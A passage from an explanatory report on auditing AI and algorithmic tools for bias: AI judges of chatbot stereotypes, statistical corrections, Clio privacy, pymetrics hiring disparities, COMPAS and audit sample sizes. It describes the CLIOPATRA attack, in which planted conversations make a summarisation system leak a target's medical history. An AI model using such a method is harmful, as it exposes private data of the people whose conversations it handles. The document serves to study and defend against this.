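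They found no statistically significant difference in answer quality by gender or race. For every model except the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on random requests and below 1% on each task. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% when users asked for a story. Across tasks, rates were roughly twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written.

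These rates are small, but one in 1,000 would still mean 1,000 affected answers in every million. Users could not find the pattern themselves, because each sees only the answer given to their own name.

The reliability of the figures depends on the judge. The researchers asked people recruited through Prolific to rate some of the same kinds of pairs, using public chats to protect privacy. A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge's ratings rose and fell exactly in step with the average human rating, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

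| What the judge rated | Correlation with people | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian–white stereotypes | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black–white stereotypes | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic–white stereotypes | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| Which answer uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

The gender result is fairly convincing, although it rests on only 50 pairs. The result for Hispanic names is much weaker, so a low measured rate of stereotyping for those names is poor evidence that little occurred. Eloundou and colleagues also tried judges from other companies and concluded that they did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. But the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 0.69 for Hispanic names, twice GPT-4o's figure. That could be luck in a small sample, or the best judge could differ between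 groups. Either way, an organisation should test its judge separately for each group.

OpenAI still uses the method. The published contents list for its GPT-5.6 safety documentation includes a first-person fairness evaluation. OpenAI has also measured political bias, which it found was 30% lower in GPT-5 than in earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

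### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the judge when one AI model judges another. Part of the answer is to measure how often the judge is wrong and adjust the results. The adjustment uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of other outputs it leaves unflagged.

Suppose 400 of 10,000 explanations, or 4%, count a career break against the applicant. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 320 of them, but also wrongly flags 480 of the other 9,600. It flags 800 in total, or 8%, which is twice the true rate. Most of the flags are wrong, even though the judge classifies about 94% of the explanations correctly.

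The flagged rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false ones. Solving for the true rate gives:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.08 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.75} = 0.04$$

The correction matters even more when comparing groups. Suppose a second group has the same true rate of 4%, but the judge's specificity for that group is only 0.90, perhaps because it wrongly flags explanations that mention parental leave. The judge will flag 12.8% of the second group's explanations and 8% of the first's, even though the tool treats both groups identically. A bigger sample doesn't correct the judge's errors. With 10,000 explanations from each group, z would be about 11, so chance could be ruled out, but the disparity would still come entirely from the judge.

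Correcting both groups with the same average specificity makes the comparison between them worse. With 0.925 for both, the formula gives a true rate of 0.7% for the first group and 7.3% for the second. Each group needs its own figures, so people have to label a random sample of outputs from each group and compare their labels with the judge's.

People may have to label many outputs. If they check 200 outputs that should not be flagged and the judge gets 95% right, the specificity could plausibly be from about 0.92 to 0.98. Putting those two values into the formula gives true rates of 0% and 7.7%. For an uncommon problem, this uncertainty can easily be larger than the problem's true rate. The formula also assumes that the human labels are correct, which is doubtful for something as debatable as a harmful stereotype.

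Subtracting reverse stereotypes, as Eloundou and colleagues did, removes some of the judge's errors without a formula. If the judge flags stereotypes too often but isn't told which answer went to which user, its false positives should be equally common in both directions and cancel out. The subtraction can't recover stereotypes the judge misses.

### Telling the judge what the results are for

A judge's errors can also depend on what it is told about the purpose of the measurement. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) gave GPT-4o mini transcripts of earnings calls, in which company executives discuss their results with investors, and asked it to score each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. A second set of instructions added only one sentence, which told the model that the score would later help predict stock returns.

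That sentence changed the scores. To test them, the researchers calculated the return from buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores and selling the fifth with the lowest. Before October 2023, when the model's training data ended, trading on scores from the model given the purpose earned 1.55% a month, compared with 1.07% for the others. After that date, the returns were nearly the same, at 2.27% and 2.24%.

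The advantage disappeared after the period covered by the model's training data, when the model could not have already learned how the shares performed. If knowing the purpose had helped the model understand the transcripts, the advantage should have lasted. Most likely, the model had shifted its scores towards what it already associated with good returns. Anyone who checked the scores only against the earlier period would have thought the extra sentence improved them.

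The experiment used one small model and financial text, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for labels of bias or harm. But the problem is easy to avoid. An employer can ask its judge whether an explanation mentions a career break without adding that it suspects discrimination. The instructions in the ChatGPT study began with a sentence revealing that the researchers were assessing how far stereotypes affect chatbots. Hiding the groups should have prevented the judge from favouring one side, but the measurement would be worth repeating without that sentence.

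### Privacy

The main objection to aggregate analysis is that it processes the records of everyone who uses a system, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Publishing the results can also expose private information about them. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's protections on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, falling to 1.5% after the first summaries. The final cluster descriptions contained none that the test could detect. The test relied on an AI judge, which had correctly classified about 98% of a separate set of examples.

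These protections apply to general research. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This is understandable, because Anthropic can't ban a network of spammers without knowing which accounts belong to it. But the form of Clio most useful for oversight is therefore also the least private, and users' privacy depends on Anthropic's internal access rules.

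Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, tested how easily cluster summaries leak details from conversations. Mehta planted "canaries" (made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other distinctive strings) in a set of 3,000 artificial conversations, then searched the summaries for them. Mehta deliberately used a risky kind of summary that quotes examples. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 leaked at least one. When Mehta published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and automatically removed anything that looked like an identifier, no canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

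The 50 out of 52 result shows the risk of quoting users, but it doesn't measure Clio, which writes descriptions in its own words. The zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because the filter searched for strings that resembled the canaries and so was bound to do well. Mehta points out that the filter would miss someone described without a name or number, such as a developer from a particular town who posted about a start-up on a particular date. Losing 22 clusters also weakens oversight, because a problem that affects a small group of people may be in one of them.

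Summaries written in a model's own words can also leak private details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider who knows a little about a person and can add misleading conversations to the data may be able to make that person's private details appear in the summaries. In tests on a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations, the attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew.

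Anthropic and the researchers disagree about what this means in practice. Anthropic ran an additional privacy audit for its 2026 pilot and reported that the testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider attackers who know a study's design and plant conversations to exploit it, though they accept that an attack on the real system might take millions of conversations. The audit is decent evidence about the attacks it covered, but it doesn't show whether a determined attacker who knows the design could succeed.

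Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two datasets that differ by one conversation, $M$ the process that turns a dataset into published results, and $E$ any set of possible results. The process is differentially private if:

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one conversation can barely change the chance of any result. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the chance can change by a factor of at most about 1.1, apart from $\delta$, a small allowance for failure. The guarantee holds whatever the other conversations contain, including any that an attacker has planted.

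*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Google. The system adds random noise to the positions and sizes of the clusters and discards those that seem too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model describes each cluster from its most common keywords, without seeing any conversations.

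This protects people but loses detail. "Career break" and "rejection" might both appear as keywords without showing that one led to the other. The noise also affects small groups most. The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it is weaker for someone who has had hundreds.

An organisation that wants to check one specific thing may not need summaries. For especially sensitive subjects, Mehta suggests publishing only statistics. The employer in the example could report how many explanations its judge checked and what share of them counted a career break against the applicant, and let only a few authorised people read the applications behind those numbers.

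## Comparing results between demographic groups

An employer checking whether its screening tool treats demographic groups differently has to choose which decisions to count together and what to measure. Either choice can reverse the finding, because the same outputs can look fair across the whole company but unfair for one job, or fair by one measure but unfair by another.

### How combining jobs hides a disparity

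Suppose an employer uses a tool to select applicants for two jobs, and groups X and Y apply in equal numbers for each.

| Job | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60 | 2.89 |
| B | 180 of 300 (60%) | 165 of 300 (55%) | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Both | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 215 of 400 (53.8%) | 0.98 | 0.35 |

At job A, the tool selects people from group X at only 0.60 of group Y's rate, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 2.89). Job B slightly favours group X, but that difference could easily be chance. Because job B attracts three times as many applicants, its slight difference amounts to 15 extra selections from group X, which offset most of the 20 missing at job A. An employer looking only at the combined figures would see a ratio of 0.98 and conclude that nothing was wrong.

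A hiring tool's average results across jobs can look fair even when the tool shuts people from one group out of one kind of work. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The warehouse recommendations do not help Black applicants who were rejected for finance jobs, because the two sets of applicants were competing for different posts.

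Combining data from different jobs can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants from each group for job C and 20% from each group for job D. If 100 people from group X apply for C and 300 for D, while 300 people from group Y apply for C and 100 for D, the combined selection rates are 30% for X and 50% for Y. The ratio is 0.60 again, although the tool selected both groups at identical rates for each job. This is a version of Simpson's paradox. The gap comes from which jobs each group applied for. It may deserve attention if the employer steers group X towards job D, but changing the tool wouldn't fix it.

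A partial remedy is to compare the groups within each job and then add up the differences. For jobs C and D the total is zero, which correctly clears the tool. But disparities that run in opposite directions can cancel out, as they nearly do for jobs A and B. At job A, 80 of the 200 applicants were selected, so group X would have had 40 selections at the job's overall rate instead of 30. At job B it would have had 172.5 instead of 180. The total shortfall is just 2.5 people, so the disparities are visible only in the separate figures for each job.

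Separate figures for each job are each based on fewer people. An engineer looking for a fault in a particular model may reasonably combine results from the jobs that use it. But the job is the natural unit for judging whether applicants had a fair chance at it, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the 1978 federal guidelines also apply job by job.

### Four million applications through one vendor

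Bommasani and colleagues had unusually good data for testing how much this matters in practice. The hiring vendor pymetrics gave them records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. Pymetrics could review the paper for 30 days and ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not block publication.

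Applicants played 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The models didn't use names, and pymetrics said it tried to remove bias from each one before use. Researchers it had funded supported that claim for the seven models they inspected.

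Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate divided by the highest is 0.90. When the ratio is calculated for each position and then averaged, it is lower for Black applicants, at 0.84. With so many applications, chance can't explain a gap of almost six percentage points, but both ratios are above four-fifths, so the gap is too small to count as adverse impact under the federal rule of thumb. The vendor's earlier research had reached the same conclusion.

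### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Testing each position separately again risks false alarms. The researchers could test 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. With the usual 1-in-20 threshold, about 39 of them would show a statistically significant gap in either direction even if the models treated everybody alike. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 1 in 15,440 for each position. This would make even one false alarm unlikely, but it would also miss many real disparities at positions with only a few hundred applicants.

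The researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead. It tolerates some false alarms but limits the share of them among the positions it flags, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. It uses p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, so a z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. The method has four steps:

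1. Calculate a p-value for each position and rank the positions from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Give the position at rank $k$ out of $m$ a threshold of $0.05 \times k/m$.
3. Find the last position in the ranking whose p-value is at or below its own threshold.
4. Count that position and every position ranked before it as statistically significant.

For example, suppose an analyst tests ten positions, and the four that are not in the table have p-values above 0.2.

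| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Within its own threshold? | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.046 | 0.030 | No | No |

Four positions are significant with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, compared with six if no correction were applied and two if Bonferroni were used. The position at rank 3 misses its own threshold but is still significant because the position at rank 4 meets its threshold.

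If none of the ten positions had a real disparity, a cutoff of 0.02 would produce 0.2 false alarms on average. Four positions have p-values below 0.02, and 0.2 is 5% of four. The method uses the highest cutoff at which this percentage is at most 5%.

The guarantee is exact only under certain conditions, such as when the tests are independent. Tests for positions that share a model or some applicants aren't fully independent, so the 5% is better read as an approximate limit here.

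### Adverse impact position by position

The job-by-job comparison produced very different results from the pooled one. Adverse impact in the table again means an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, uncorrected | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
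| Adverse impact, corrected | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 39,986 applications from them, more than a quarter of the total. This share is much larger than the share of positions because some positions attract far more applicants than others. The corresponding figures for Asian applicants are 47 positions and 115,317 applications.

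Bommasani and colleagues also calculated that Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations, and Asian applicants 29,320 more, if the models had recommended them at the rate of the most selected group for each position. The pooled gap between Black and white applicants is only about 9,000 applications, which is smaller than the shortfall at those 82 positions alone.

Grouping similar jobs together hid nearly as much adverse impact as pooling all jobs. In computing and mathematical jobs, for example, 16.7% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants after correction, but the ratio for the whole occupational group was 0.81. Architecture and engineering was the only group with ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures come from at most ten positions each.

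The correction matters most for Hispanic applicants, for whom it removed 40 of the 46 positions. The need for it is less clear for an employer with a single position, which has run one test and has no reason to adjust for hundreds of tests at other companies. The researchers add that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to an agency choosing which employers to investigate.

Sex made little difference by itself. After correction, the researchers found adverse impact against women at 17 positions and against men at one. But when they combined race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their own subgroup. Some of that increase may come from the method, which compares each group with whichever group did best. With more and smaller groups, at least one is more likely to have an unusually high rate by chance, which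 lowers the other groups' ratios.

The same problem could inflate the main results slightly but can't explain them. Hispanic applicants submitted nearly as many applications as Black applicants, but the same method found adverse impact against Hispanic applicants in only six positions.

Black applicants sent 26% of their applications to positions with adverse impact, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Two news reports, Stanford HAI's and Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*, wrongly give 26% as the share of applicants.

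Stanford HAI also wrote that the tools "increase racial bias". The data can't establish this, because the researchers didn't observe the same employers hiring without the tools. Employers can also discriminate without pymetrics. In an experiment with invented CVs, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters found that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names when filling 7% of positions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 10.6%, because the invented CVs were equally strong by design, while the real pymetrics applicants may have differed in more than race.

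### Rejection from every position

Comparing results one job at a time still misses what happens to a person across applications. Someone may unknowingly apply to several companies that use the same vendor and get the same answer from each. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when the models recommend a person for none of the positions that person applied to.

About 84% of applicants in the data applied to only one position. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four, 10% received no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4%, or about 21 people, received none.

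Some people would be unlucky every time even if the decisions had nothing to do with each other, so the researchers calculated how often that would happen. If $s_1$ to $s_k$ are the selection rates of the $k$ positions a person applied to, the chance of no recommendations under independence is:

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

On average the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If each application were independently rejected at that rate, the chance of being rejected every time would be about 3% for four applications, compared with the observed 10%, and about 1 in 6,000 for ten. The researchers calculated their baseline more accurately, using the actual rejection rates for the positions each person chose. The observed rate of systemic rejection was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

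This is unsurprising because pymetrics stored an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications, so models that gave similar weight to the same traits would tend to reject the same people. In 42 cases, different employers shared one model, which would give an applicant the same score at each employer. But few people in the data applied to two employers with the same model, so most of the effect must come from models that were similar but not identical.

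Correlated rejections aren't necessarily a fault. Ten employers who each interviewed a candidate carefully might all turn that person down for good reasons. The independence baseline doesn't account for this, because it effectively replaces the one candidate with ten randomly chosen people, some of whom will be stronger.

To see whether ordinary hiring also produces more systemic rejection than the baseline, the researchers used an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The baseline, which assumes that employers decide independently, predicted that 57.7% of applicants with two applications would hear from neither employer, and the actual figure was 58.2%. For applicants with ten applications, it predicted that 6.4% would hear from no employer, and the actual figure was 3.2%. Overall, the differences were no bigger than chance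 would produce. The researchers therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because Kline and colleagues made their invented applicants about equally attractive to isolate the effect of race and other characteristics. No candidate was weak at everything, so employers had little to agree about. The experiment also didn't send an identical CV to many companies, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat CVs with the same name and certain other details as one person. With real applicants, separate employers would probably reject some of the same people too. The pymetrics results are clearly correlated, but we still don't know how much of the correlation would disappear if each employer used a different vendor.

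A simulation gives some reason to think that the rejected people weren't hopeless candidates. The researchers asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants, and obtained results for 939. At least 52 models recommended each of those 939 applicants. But nobody applies for every kind of job, so the researchers also simulated people applying more widely, but only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen. Those people would need 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if rejections were independent.

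An employer sees only its own decisions, so it can't find this pattern however carefully it breaks down its records. The vendor can find it because it holds the records of every employer it serves.

### Limits of the hiring data

Only about 40% of the applicants gave their race, and the researchers tested a position only if at least 30 of its applicants had done so. They expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected. The totals are probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who disclose their race differ from those who don't.

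More seriously, nobody measured whether the recommendations predicted good work. Bommasani and colleagues don't know how the rejected applicants would have performed, or even how the recommended ones did. Without that evidence, nobody can tell whether the employers could justify the adverse impact, or whether less discriminatory models would have served them equally well. The data also don't include the employers' final decisions.

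Co-author Dan Jurafsky told Stanford University that the cause of the disparities is also unknown. The study covers one vendor, Pymetrics, which used games, and its data end in 2022, before most employers had heard of screening CVs with a language model. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

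### The COMPAS dispute

When the correct answers are known, an analyst can compare error rates between groups as well as selection rates. A tool can pass one measure and fail another.

The recruiter's screening tool illustrates this in the version of the example where the panel found a smaller share of the women suitable. The tool made mistakes at the same 20% rates for both sexes, so it was fair by that measure. But 80% of the men it recommended were suitable (240 of 300), compared with 57% of the women (80 of 140). These percentages are the tool's positive predictive value (PPV) for each group, the share of people given a label who really belong in that category. A recruiter who noticed that recommended women were less often suitable might start to discount the tool's recommendations for all of them.

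The best-known argument over this conflict concerned COMPAS, the rearrest prediction tool from the Loomis case. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated about 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

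Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Among defendants labelled medium or high risk, about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested. A judge could therefore read the label as indicating roughly the same risk for both groups.

Both sets of figures were correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why they could hardly have come out otherwise, using a formula that links the false positive rate (FPR) to the false negative rate (FNR), the PPV and the base rate $b$, which is the share of the group who are rearrested:

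$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people will be rearrested. If the tool misses 40% of them, it correctly flags 300. If the PPV is 0.6, those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the tool flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are 40% of the 500 people who will not be rearrested, so the false positive rate is 40%. With the same miss rate and PPV, a group with a base rate of 0.3 has a false positive rate of about 17%.

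| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, out of 1,000 | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (FNR 0.4) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged (PPV 0.6) | 200 | 120 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool misses the same share of future arrests in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable in both. But people who won't be rearrested are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the group with the higher base rate. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 40% without changing the share of arrests missed would mean flagging 280 people there who won't be rearrested, instead of 120. The PPV for that group would then fall to 39%.

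When two groups have different base rates, no imperfect tool that flags anyone correctly can have the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate for both. In Broward County, about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were rearrested. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores that haven't been reduced to a yes or no.

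Whether Northpointe or ProPublica was right is not a mathematical question. Northpointe holds that a risk label must mean the same thing whoever receives it, or judges would need to interpret it differently by race. On this view, one group's higher false positive rate follows from its higher rate of rearrest and doesn't show that the tool misjudged anyone. ProPublica's concern is the defendant who won't be rearrested. That person faces a greater risk of a harmful label because other people of the same race are rearrested more often, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by unfair treatment.

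Northpointe's case also depends on rearrest being the right outcome to predict. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference in rearrest rates reflects policing. A label that predicts rearrest equally well for both groups may then overstate the risk that a Black defendant will offend.

The conflict is also easy to overuse as an excuse for unequal error rates. In the recruiter's original example, the panel found half of each group suitable, but the tool missed 40% of the suitable women and 20% of the suitable men. The base rates were equal, so they can't explain that gap. Even when base rates differ, a more accurate tool reduces the conflict. With a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the two false positive rates in the table would be 20% and 9% instead of 40% and 17%.

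### When equalising rates does harm

An organisation could respond to unequal rates by setting a different cutoff for each group so that the rates match. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, argue that this can hurt the people it is supposed to help. Their main example is lung cancer screening.

A scan can catch a cancer early, but it can also lead to needless anxiety, biopsies and surgery. The benefit outweighs the harm only for people at high enough risk. One proposed cutoff is an estimated risk of 2%. Coots and colleagues used a standard risk calculator to apply it to people in a large US screening trial, then worked out which cutoffs would equalise the results between demographic groups.

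| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recommended for screening at 2% | 35% | 74% | 36% | 62% |
| Cutoff needed to screen 62% of each group | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Share of people with cancer missed at 2% | 28% | 10% | 44% | 13% |
| Cutoff needed to miss about 15% in each group | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Equal screening rates would deny scans to Black people with a risk between 2% and 2.6%, who would be expected to benefit from them. They would also send Asian and Hispanic people with a risk as low as 1.2% for scans expected to do them more harm than good. Equalising the share of missed cancers would have similar effects, though the cutoffs would move less for Black people, the group with the highest risk.

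Many of the complaints about unequal error rates in screening have also been about Black people. The official US criteria recommend annual scans for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked the equivalent of at least a pack a day for 20 years and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Other researchers had found that these criteria miss a larger share of lung cancers among Black people than among white people. With the risk calculator and a single 2% cutoff, Black people had the lowest share of missed cancers. The figures come from different populations, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that better estimates of each person's risk can close a gap without a target for equal rates.

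The argument relies on the risk estimates being accurate for every group. If the calculator underestimates Hispanic people's risk, some of those it puts at 1.2% are really above 2%, and a lower cutoff would help them. A miss rate of 44% is a good reason to check whether, among people with the same estimated risk, the same share of each group goes on to develop cancer. If the shares differ, the model needs fixing. If they match, the unequal miss rates reflect how risk is spread within each group.

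It also carries over only partly to hiring. Nobody is worse off for receiving a scan they needed, and giving one person a scan doesn't usually stop another from getting one. Nearly every applicant wants to be recommended for a job, but interview places are limited. Lowering the cutoff for one group of applicants therefore mostly moves opportunities from some applicants to others, so the objection that everyone loses doesn't apply. An employer might still make worse hires, depending on how well the scores predict performance, which nobody knows in the pymetrics case.

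The choice of measure should therefore depend on how the decision affects people. The false positive rate matters a lot for a label that can keep someone in jail, as does the share of suitable people the tool passes over for a scarce benefit such as an interview. An organisation can guard against choosing the measure that makes its tool look best by naming its main measure before it sees the results. If it also publishes the numbers of each kind of correct and incorrect decision, by group and by job, outsiders can calculate other measures themselves.

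## How many cases a check needs, and how to repeat it

The further an organisation breaks down its results by job or group, the fewer people each figure covers. To learn how its system treats a small subgroup, it has to work out how many of that subgroup's cases to check. If it checks a live system every month, it also needs a test that stays reliable when repeated.

### How a failing subgroup passes an audit

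Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate for a system is 5%. The system fails in 15% of cases for a subgroup that makes up 1% of all cases, and in 2% of cases for everyone else. The overall failure rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 15% = 2.13%, well below the limit.

In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) calculated that this system has a 0.85 probability of passing an audit of 400 random cases. The audit allows at most 11 failures, rather than 20 (5% of 400), because the auditor wants to be 97.5% confident that the true failure rate is below the 5% limit.

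On average, four of the 400 cases come from the subgroup, and fewer than one of those fails. Even if the system failed every member of the subgroup, the overall failure rate would be just under 3%, and the audit would pass the system nearly half the time.

Checking more random cases makes a pass more likely. With 1,600 cases a pass is almost certain, and it is correct, because the system's overall failure rate is below 5%. But it doesn't show that the rate is below 5% for every group the system serves.

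The data are synthetic, because deVadoss chose the failure rates and tested no real system. The calculation therefore shows how little an overall pass reveals about a subgroup, but it doesn't measure how often deployed systems have a subgroup like this one.

### What a guarantee for the subgroup costs

To clear the subgroup at the same level of confidence, the auditor needs at least 72 subgroup cases, and 72 are enough only if none fails. A system with an acceptable failure rate of 2% would have no failures in 72 cases less than a quarter of the time. For an 80% chance of passing such a system, the auditor needs 312 subgroup cases and can allow at most eight failures.

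If the subgroup's share of all cases is $m$, a random sample of $n$ cases contains about $n \times m$ of its members. Setting that equal to 312 gives the size of the whole audit:

$$n = \frac{312}{m}$$

For a subgroup of 1%, this is 31,200 cases. Halving the subgroup's share doubles the audit.

| Subgroup's share of cases | Chance that an audit of 400 passes the system | Random cases needed to clear the subgroup |
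|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 31,200 |
| 2% | 80% | 15,600 |
| 5% | 63% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 33% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4% | 1,560 |

In stratified sampling, the auditor sorts the cases by group, then draws a set number from each. Drawing 312 from the subgroup and 400 from everyone else, for example, reduces the sample from 31,200 cases to 712. deVadoss applies the 1/m scaling to stratified audits too, which makes sense if the auditor has to spend time or money on each case before learning its group. If the records already show the group, sorting takes little effort. Most of the effort usually goes into having an expert decide what the right answer was, and the expert has to do that for only 712 cases.

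Sutariya and Petersen (2025) built a chest X-ray test set this way in *meval*. They sampled up to 35 images for each of 11 diagnostic labels in each of five racial groups, which gave 1,757 images from a collection of 41,168.

A stratified sample doesn't resemble the population, so to estimate the overall failure rate, the auditor has to weight each group's rate by its real share of cases. Without weighting, the 712 cases in the example would give about 7.7% instead of 2.13%.

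Stratified sampling also can't create cases that don't exist. An employer with 2,000 applicants has about 20 from a subgroup of 1%. Even if a check found no failures among all 20, it could not rule out a failure rate of almost 17%.

### The smallest gap a subgroup can show

A similar calculation gives the number of people needed to detect a difference in selection rates. If the comparison group is large enough for its rate to be nearly exact, the subgroup needs roughly:

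$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, s(1-s)}{d^2}$$

Here $s$ is the comparison group's selection rate and $d$ is the gap. The 1.96 is the usual significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

Suppose a tool recommends 50% of most applicants and 40% of a subgroup, an impact ratio of 0.8. By the formula, the check needs about 200 subgroup members. If the rates are 10% and 8%, the ratio is the same but the check needs nearly 1,800. At a given ratio, lower rates require larger subgroups, so employers with the most applicants per job need the largest ones. Halving the gap between the two rates quadruples the number needed.

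If a subgroup is too small, even the most extreme result is not statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the minimums in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a system rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least nine members of a subgroup of ten for the difference to be significant. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, a subgroup needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant, even when all of them are rejected.

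### Inconclusive results

Suppose the tool recommends 15 of 40 people in a subgroup and 50% of everyone else. The impact ratio is 0.75, but z is only about 1.6, so the gap isn't statistically significant. The subgroup's true selection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 53%, which puts the ratio between about 0.45 and 1.05. The tool may be recommending people in the subgroup at less than half the rate of everyone else, or at a slightly higher rate.

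In a case like this, the result depends on the test's starting assumption. Ferrara and colleagues assume that the system treats the subgroup equally until the data show otherwise, so their test would report no significant violation. deVadoss starts from the assumption that the system exceeds the limit, and a sample this small could never show that it doesn't. An organisation should therefore choose the starting assumption before the check, and report the range as well as the verdict.

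Ferrara and colleagues repeatedly split the COMPAS data at random, trained a model on one part and tested it on the other. Under a simple rule that flagged any gap above ten percentage points, one small subgroup showed a violation in about half of the splits. Under their own test, the gap was never significant. Their test is more stable than the simple rule, whose result depended on how the data happened to be split, but the gap for a small subgroup will nearly always be non-significant, whether or not the model treats that subgroup fairly.

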